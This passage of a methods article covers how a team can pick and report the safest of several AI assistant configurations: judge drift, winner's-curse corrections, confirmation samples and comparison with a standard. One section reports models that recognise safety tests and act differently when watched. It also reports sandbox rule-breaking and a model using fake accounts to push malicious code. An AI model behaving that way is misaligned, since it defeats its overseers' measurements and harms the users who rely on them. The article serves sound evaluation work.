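The team can detect a drifting judge with little effort by storing every output and rescoring a sample before launch. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) recommends recording the judge's version and prompt, and warns that a judge's validation doesn't automatically carry over to a new underlying model. To detect changes in the configurations themselves, the team has to rerun some of the early prompts.

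User behaviour also changes over time, and OpenAI notes that changes in users, tasks and settings complicate comparisons between models. If a team tests A on January's conversations and B on June's, most of the difference in measured harm rates may come from the conversations rather than the configurations.

### Models that recognise tests

The 2026 International AI Safety Report, quoted in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026), concluded that models now behave differently when they recognise that they are in a test. The UK AI Security Institute (2026), in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, found that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases. Considering the possibility doesn't always change what a model does, so we can't tell from this figure alone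 how far the measured harm rates are off.

Let r be the share of test runs in which a configuration recognises the test, p₁ its harm rate in those runs, and p₀ its harm rate in the others. The measured rate is

r × p₁ + (1 − r) × p₀

If users' requests don't look like tests, the rate that matters after deployment is p₀. Suppose A and B never cause harm when they recognise a test, and their harm rates in deployment are 1 and 2 percent. If A recognises 20 percent of the tests and B recognises 70 percent, A's measured rate is 0.8 percent and B's is 0.6 percent. The team will then tend to choose B, and more runs will make the team more confident in that choice.

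If both configurations recognise 96 percent of the tests, the ranking is correct, but the measured harm rates fall to 0.04 and 0.08 percent. The team would need about 59,000 runs per configuration instead of 2,316 to detect the difference with 80 percent power.

Recognition of tests does differ between models. cheema (2026), in the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, compares figures from Anthropic's automated audits. An investigator with access to the model's internal state reviewed each transcript, and a judge scored whether awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice. The judge found that it had in 43 percent of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, 36 percent for Opus 5.5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect on Mythos 5.2's behaviour.

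The missing estimate could matter for close comparisons. In the sandbox test described earlier, Mythos 5.2 broke the rules in 3.1 percent of scenarios and Opus 5.5 in 3.3 percent. If the audit's recognition shares applied to that test, and if recognition always prevented a violation, the rates without recognition would be about 5.4 percent for Mythos 5.2 and 5.2 percent for Opus 5.5, reversing their order. Neither assumption has direct support, since the audit was a different test. But no plausible difference in recognition would close the 36-point gap between Mythos 5.2 and Mythos 5.

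According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but they disagree on whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the test. The test results would look the same either way. For a team choosing between the models, improved training would be a reason to pick the newer one, while test recognition would be a reason to distrust the comparison.

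Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse than it is. Contrary to its expectations, OpenAI found that models that often reason about the test itself, a habit it calls metagaming, respected warnings more in production than in comparable tests. Its experiments suggest that this depends partly on what the model infers the test is measuring. For example, a model that concludes it is in a problem-solving test might treat a warning as an obstacle to get around. Models with better test scores still tended to behave better in production, so the tests remained useful for comparing models.

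### Testing in several set-ups

No single set-up avoids all of these problems, so the team can spread its runs over several. Suppose A's true harm rate is one percentage point lower than B's on average over all reasonable set-ups, but the gap varies between set-ups with a standard deviation of one point. B is then truly safer in about 16 percent of set-ups. If the team runs each configuration 500 times in one randomly chosen set-up, it will wrongly prefer B about 21 percent of the time. If it instead runs each configuration 50 times in each of ten set-ups, the error rate falls to about 11 percent. The total number of runs is the same, so this takes little extra effort if the additional set-ups are easy to create.

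The team should fix the list of set-ups before it sees any results. Li and colleagues did this with their grid, and their XSTest result shows that someone who can choose the set-up afterwards can also choose the winner. The team can check how much its choice depends on the test by reporting the share of set-ups in which the leader loses.

An equal average over set-ups is right only if each one matters equally. Suppose the team tests A and B in four kinds of use:

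| Configuration | Short chats | Long chats | Other languages | Use with tools | Equal average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 3.0% | 1.0% | 3.0% |
| B | 1.9% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.1% | 2.0% | 2.1% |

If the team knows each kind's share of real traffic, it can weight the harm rates by those shares. Assuming the other three kinds are equally common, A is safer than B unless use with tools makes up more than about 64 percent of traffic. If the team is sure the share is below that, it can choose A without a more precise estimate.

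Logs of past conversations provide both the shares and realistic prompts. OpenAI takes a fixed set of production conversations, removes identifying details, and has different models continue from the same point. For tasks with tools, another language model simulates the tools' responses from a snapshot of the files and the recorded calls. This gives every model the same context and removes many signs of a test, but OpenAI warns that inconsistencies in the simulated responses can still reveal the test. The model deployed at the time wrote the earlier replies in each conversation, so its habits may affect how a new model continues.

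### Choosing by the worst case

If the team can't predict its traffic, or expects attackers to move to the set-up where the model is weakest, it can choose the configuration with the lowest worst-case harm rate across the set-ups. In the table, that is B, whose worst rate is 2.1 percent, compared with 3.0 percent for A. An attacker who can choose the kind of use would do less damage with B, although B's average harm rate is twice A's.

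*Distributionally robust selection* applies when the team has partial knowledge of the traffic mix. The team lists the mixes it considers plausible, calculates each configuration's harm rate under the worst of them, and chooses the configuration with the lowest worst-case rate. If the list includes every possible mix, this is the worst-case rule. If the team rules out mixes in which more than half of the traffic involves tools, A's worst rate is 1.75 percent and B's is 2.05 percent, so the team chooses A. In 2020, Weiwei Fan, Jeff Hong and Xiaowei Zhang published ranking-and-selection procedures for a finite list of plausible distributions.

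The result can therefore depend on which set-ups are on the list. A single set-up in which A does badly will make the worst-case rule reject A, even if hardly anyone uses the system that way. The rule also gives no protection against real uses that the list leaves out, which is the same weakness a fixed list of attacks has.

Worst-case selection also needs many more runs. With eight configurations and four set-ups, the team's 4,000 runs give 125 runs to each combination. The highest of several noisy rates tends to overestimate the true worst rate, most of all when the true rates are similar. B would produce about 2.5 harmful outputs per set-up on average, but its worst observed rate would average about 3.3 percent, compared with 3.0 or 3.1 percent for A. The team would wrongly choose A nearly 60 percent of the time. With ten times as many runs, it would correctly choose B about 85 percent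 of the time.

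## Estimating the harm rate of the chosen configuration

If the team estimates the chosen configuration's harm rate from the test used to choose it, the estimate will on average be too low. The team picked the configuration for its low harm rate in that test, and that low rate was partly luck.

If all eight configurations had a true harm rate of 2 percent and were run 500 times each, each would produce 10 harmful outputs on average, but the lowest of the eight counts would average 5.8, a rate of 1.16 percent. The configuration with the lowest count would have an observed rate below 2 percent in 99 of 100 such tests. Its 95 percent Wilson interval would lie entirely below the true rate 7.6 percent of the time, compared with 1 percent for a configuration chosen before testing. With 48 such configurations, the lowest observed rate would average 0.76 percent.

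Economists call this the winner's curse. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) distinguishes two versions, one measured against the true rate of the chosen configuration and the other against the true rate of the safest. In the eight-configuration example with equal allocation, the lowest observed rate averages 0.97 percent. The chosen configuration's true rate averages 1.11 percent, because the team sometimes picks B instead of A, the safest configuration. On average, the observed rate is therefore 0.14 points below the chosen configuration's true rate, but only 0.03 points below A's. In every test, the difference between these two errors equals the simple regret, which averages 0.11 points here.

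The bias is large enough to affect public rankings. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated the bias in the top score on 14 language-model benchmarks at 0.09 to 3.86 percentage points. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks, the estimate was 0.9 points. The top score there rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than that.

### Distortion from adaptive allocation

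An adaptive rule also biases the estimates of the other configurations, but upward. Suppose the team gives each configuration 50 runs, drops any that produces three or more harmful outputs, and continues the rest to 500 runs. The team drops B, which has a true rate of 2 percent, in 8 percent of tests, and its observed rate in those tests averages 6.5 percent. When B survives, the later runs dilute any luck in the first 50, and its observed rate averages 1.96 percent. Over all tests, B's observed rate averages 2.3 percent.

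Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, proved that this happens whenever a rule favours options that have done well so far. Their title refers to rewards, which come out too low, so harm rates come out too high. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, object that the result holds only for an option named in advance and a fixed stopping time. Choosing the best-looking option, or stopping when one looks good enough, pushes the other way. For a configuration named in advance, they give the bias as

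−Cov(p̂, N) / E[N]

where p̂ is the observed harm rate and N the number of runs. In the example, B has fewer runs when its observed rate is high, so the covariance is negative and the bias is positive.

The bias can also affect quantities that played no part in the choice. *Point estimation for adaptive trial designs II* (Robertson, Choodari-Oskooei et al., 2022) cites guidance from the US drug regulator that estimates can be biased for any outcome correlated with the main one. For the team, this includes the rate of wrongful refusals, because a configuration that happened to refuse more often during the test would also have looked safer.

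### A fresh confirmation sample

The simplest remedy is to measure the winner again:

1. Before testing, set aside part of the budget and a set of prompts for confirmation.
2. Choose a configuration using the rest.
3. Run the chosen configuration, unchanged, on the reserved prompts.
4. Report the harm rate and interval from these runs alone.

The new runs did not influence the choice, so their harm rate is right on average. But keeping runs for confirmation leaves fewer for choosing. The table shows three ways to divide the 4,000 runs between confirmation and choosing by sequential halving. The fourth column gives the Wilson interval if A produces its expected number of harmful outputs. The last column gives the chance that A's confirmation runs show, with 95 percent one-sided confidence, that its harm rate is below 2 percent. This requires at most 4, 12 or 29 harmful outputs for the three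 splits.

| Runs for choosing | Runs for confirming | Chance of choosing A | Typical interval for A | Chance that A passes a 2% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,500 | 500 | 96% | 0.43 to 2.32% | 44% |
| 3,000 | 1,000 | 95% | 0.54 to 1.83% | 79% |
| 2,000 | 2,000 | 89% | 0.65 to 1.54% | 98% |

If the team has to show that its choice has a harm rate below 2 percent, the even split is the best of the three plans. With it, the team chooses and confirms A about 87 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent for the second plan and 42 percent for the first. If the limit were 5 percent, 500 confirmation runs would be plenty. A team that only wants the safest of the eight, and doesn't have to state a rate, should use all its runs for choosing, because simple regret depends only on which configuration it picks.

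In the rare version, even a clean sheet in 1,000 confirmation runs would only show that the rate is below about 0.3 percent.

The reserved prompts lose their value if they influence the choice in any way. If A fails and the team then tries B on the same prompts, it is selecting again, so it should split the permitted error between the two attempts. Automatic prompt writers are a bigger risk because they may use the same questions for many rounds. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, had language models rewrite their own instructions and keep a rewrite whenever it scored better. The final score was 13 to 20 points above the accuracy on 600 held-out questions when the same 16 questions were reused throughout, and 1 to 5 points above it with 256 questions. Scoring the first and last instructions on 64 fresh questions removed the average bias in the reported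 improvement, but single estimates were still off by about 6 points.

A team can also get more from a split with *cross-fitting*, in which it chooses a configuration on one half and measures it on the other, then swaps the halves and averages the two results. If the team chooses a different configuration each time, the average describes its selection method rather than any one configuration. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) builds on this for prompt searches. Its method freezes the shortlist when the search ends, then splits a separate set of questions many times, using one part to weight the candidates and the other to score them. This estimates how well a tuning procedure performs, but a team about to deploy A needs A's own harm rate.

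### Corrections that use the same runs

If the budget is already spent, the team can correct the winner's rate statistically. One way is *shrinkage*, which moves each observed rate towards the average of all the configurations. The beta-binomial version describes the spread of true harm rates with a Beta(a, b) distribution. After h harmful outputs in n runs, the estimate is

(a + h) / (a + b + n)

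so the prior counts as a + b extra runs with a harmful outputs. The team can choose a and b to match the mean and spread of the observed rates, after subtracting the part of the spread that chance would produce. If all eight configurations had the same true rate, almost nothing would be left of the spread, and the estimates would all move close to the shared average, as they should.

The eight true rates in the example have a mean of 4.9 percent and a standard deviation of 3 points, which gives a = 2.4 and b = 46.6. Five harmful outputs in 500 runs then give an estimate of 1.35 percent, which is too high because A's true rate is 1 percent. Berman and colleagues warn that the estimate can be too high when one option is much better than the rest, and that a few options give only a rough estimate of the spread. Shrinkage is more helpful when configurations have had different numbers of runs.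 A configuration with no harmful outputs in 50 runs gets an estimate of 2.4 percent, so it no longer looks safer than one with 5 in 500.

The intervals are less trustworthy than the estimates because they depend on the assumed shape of the spread. Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2023), in *Inference on Winners*, simulated the choice of neighbourhoods with high economic mobility in 50 US regions. Intervals from shrinkage with a normal prior contained the true value from 1 percent to just over 80 percent of the time, depending on the region.

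Their own method needs no prior. The winner's rate had to be below the runner-up's, or it would not have won, so its possible values follow a normal distribution cut off at the runner-up's rate. Let x be the winner's observed rate, σ its standard error and r the runner-up's observed rate. If the true rate is p, the chance of a winning rate of x or lower is

Φ((x − p)/σ) / Φ((r − p)/σ)

The corrected estimate is the p for which this equals one half, and the 95 percent interval runs between the values of p that give 0.975 and 0.025.

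With 5 harmful outputs for A and 10 for B, the corrected estimate is 1.01 percent, so the correction hardly matters. If B had produced only 6, the estimate would be 1.55 percent and the upper limit about 4.7 percent. A narrow win is weak evidence about the winner's rate, and the interval can become extremely wide. Andrews and colleagues recommend a hybrid interval, which never extends beyond a cautious interval that is valid whichever configuration wins. With 5 harmful outputs for A and 6 for B, the hybrid caps the upper limit at about 2.5 percent.

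The hybrid interval contains the winner's true harm rate 95 percent of the time, averaged over all possible winners. The uncapped interval also has 95 percent coverage for each possible winner separately, which is a stronger guarantee than most teams need. Both treat the estimated rates as normal with known standard errors, an approximation that is rough when a configuration has produced five harmful outputs and unusable when it has produced none. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) presents the *zoom correction*, which also works without the normal assumption and allows any dependence between candidates, including dependence from testing them on the same prompts.

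Xu and colleagues use resampling instead. They repeatedly draw a random subset of the questions (268 of the 500 for SWE-bench Verified), find the winner on that subset, and record how far its score there exceeds its score on the full set. The correction is the average excess, scaled down because the full set is larger. When they chose a winner on half of each benchmark and checked it on the other half, the correction reduced the average error in the winner's score from 2.38 to 0.73 points. Berman and colleagues found that such corrections depend heavily on the size of the subset. In their simulations with two options, cross-fitting had the least bias when the options were similar, and the uncorrected estimate was best when they were far apart.

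No correction helps if the deployed system meets different conditions from the tested one. Andrews and colleagues reanalysed a US trial of job training at 13 sites, in which the programme raised earnings at the San Jose site by more than $6,500 over two years. A replication at 12 other sites found an average loss of $1,135. The programme's effect was different at those sites, and the winner's curse explains almost none of the gap, because San Jose had won by so much that the correction changed its estimate by at most $3. A confirmation sample from the same prompts as the original test would not reveal such a difference either.

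### Safest of these, or safe enough

Most of the procedures described so far would recommend a configuration even if all eight were unsafe. If the team allows a harm rate of at most 0.5 percent, it should deploy none of the configurations in the example, yet sequential halving would still pick A 97 percent of the time.

Ranking-and-selection researchers call the alternative *comparison with a standard*. The standard may be a fixed limit or the version already in use. Goldsman and Nelson (1998), in *Statistical Screening, Selection, and Multiple Comparison Procedures in Computer Simulation*, give a two-stage procedure, restated here for harm rates:

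1. Set the indifference zone δ, the confidence 1 − α and a first-stage size n₀, and find the constants g and h for them.
2. Run every configuration, and the standard too if its rate is unknown, in two stages as under Rinott's rule, with g in place of Rinott's constant.
3. Choose the configuration with the lowest harm rate if it beats the standard by more than δh/g. Otherwise choose none and keep the standard.

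If no configuration is better than the standard, the procedure keeps the standard with probability at least 1 − α. If the best configuration beats both the standard and every other configuration by at least δ, the procedure chooses it with probability at least 1 − α. Between these cases, for example when A is better than the limit by less than δ, it may well choose none. That is the safer mistake if the standard is a version that already works, but a serious one if choosing none means having no product.

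The procedure in Kim (2003), *Comparison with a Standard via Fully Sequential Procedures*, drops configurations during testing and needs far fewer runs than the two-stage procedure. In one simulated test with five alternatives, it took 419 observations, compared with 1,918 for the two-stage procedure. Kim also warns against using the same prompts for every configuration when the standard is a fixed number. If the prompts happen to be easy, all eight configurations look safe at once, and one of them is more likely to meet the limit by luck. When the standard is the current version, the team can avoid this problem by running that version on the same prompts.

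A team may prefer a list of acceptable configurations to a single winner. The procedure in *Good Arm Identification via Bandit Feedback* (2017) reports each option as soon as the evidence shows that it meets a fixed threshold, and stops when it determines that none of the remaining options meet it.

### What to report

Robertson and colleagues recommend that trial designers decide how they will estimate the effect before the trial starts, and prefer unbiased or bias-reduced estimates where these exist. The same applies here, since a team that sees several estimates first can pick the lowest. For the eight assistants, with 1,000 runs kept for confirmation and people reading all of those outputs, the report might contain:

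| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Candidates tried | Eight, with no others built or discarded |
| Allocation rule | Sequential halving on 3,000 runs, in three rounds of 1,000, with the same shuffled prompts for every configuration |
| Stopping rule | Fixed budget, with no early stopping |
| Judge's errors | For A, the judge caught 9 of 10 harmful outputs and flagged 20 of 990 harmless ones |
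| Confirmed estimate | 10 harmful outputs in 1,000 fresh runs, or 1.0 percent (95 percent interval 0.54 to 1.83) |

The number of candidates has to include prompts that an automatic search wrote and rejected, because each one was another chance for a lucky result. Readers also need the judge's error rates for the runner-up, since the chosen configuration could have won only because the judge was stricter with the runner-up. Xu and colleagues would also report how often each candidate comes first when the questions are resampled, which shows how easily another configuration could have won. Any harm rates listed for configurations that dropped out should come with the number of runs behind each one and a note that these rates tend to be too high.
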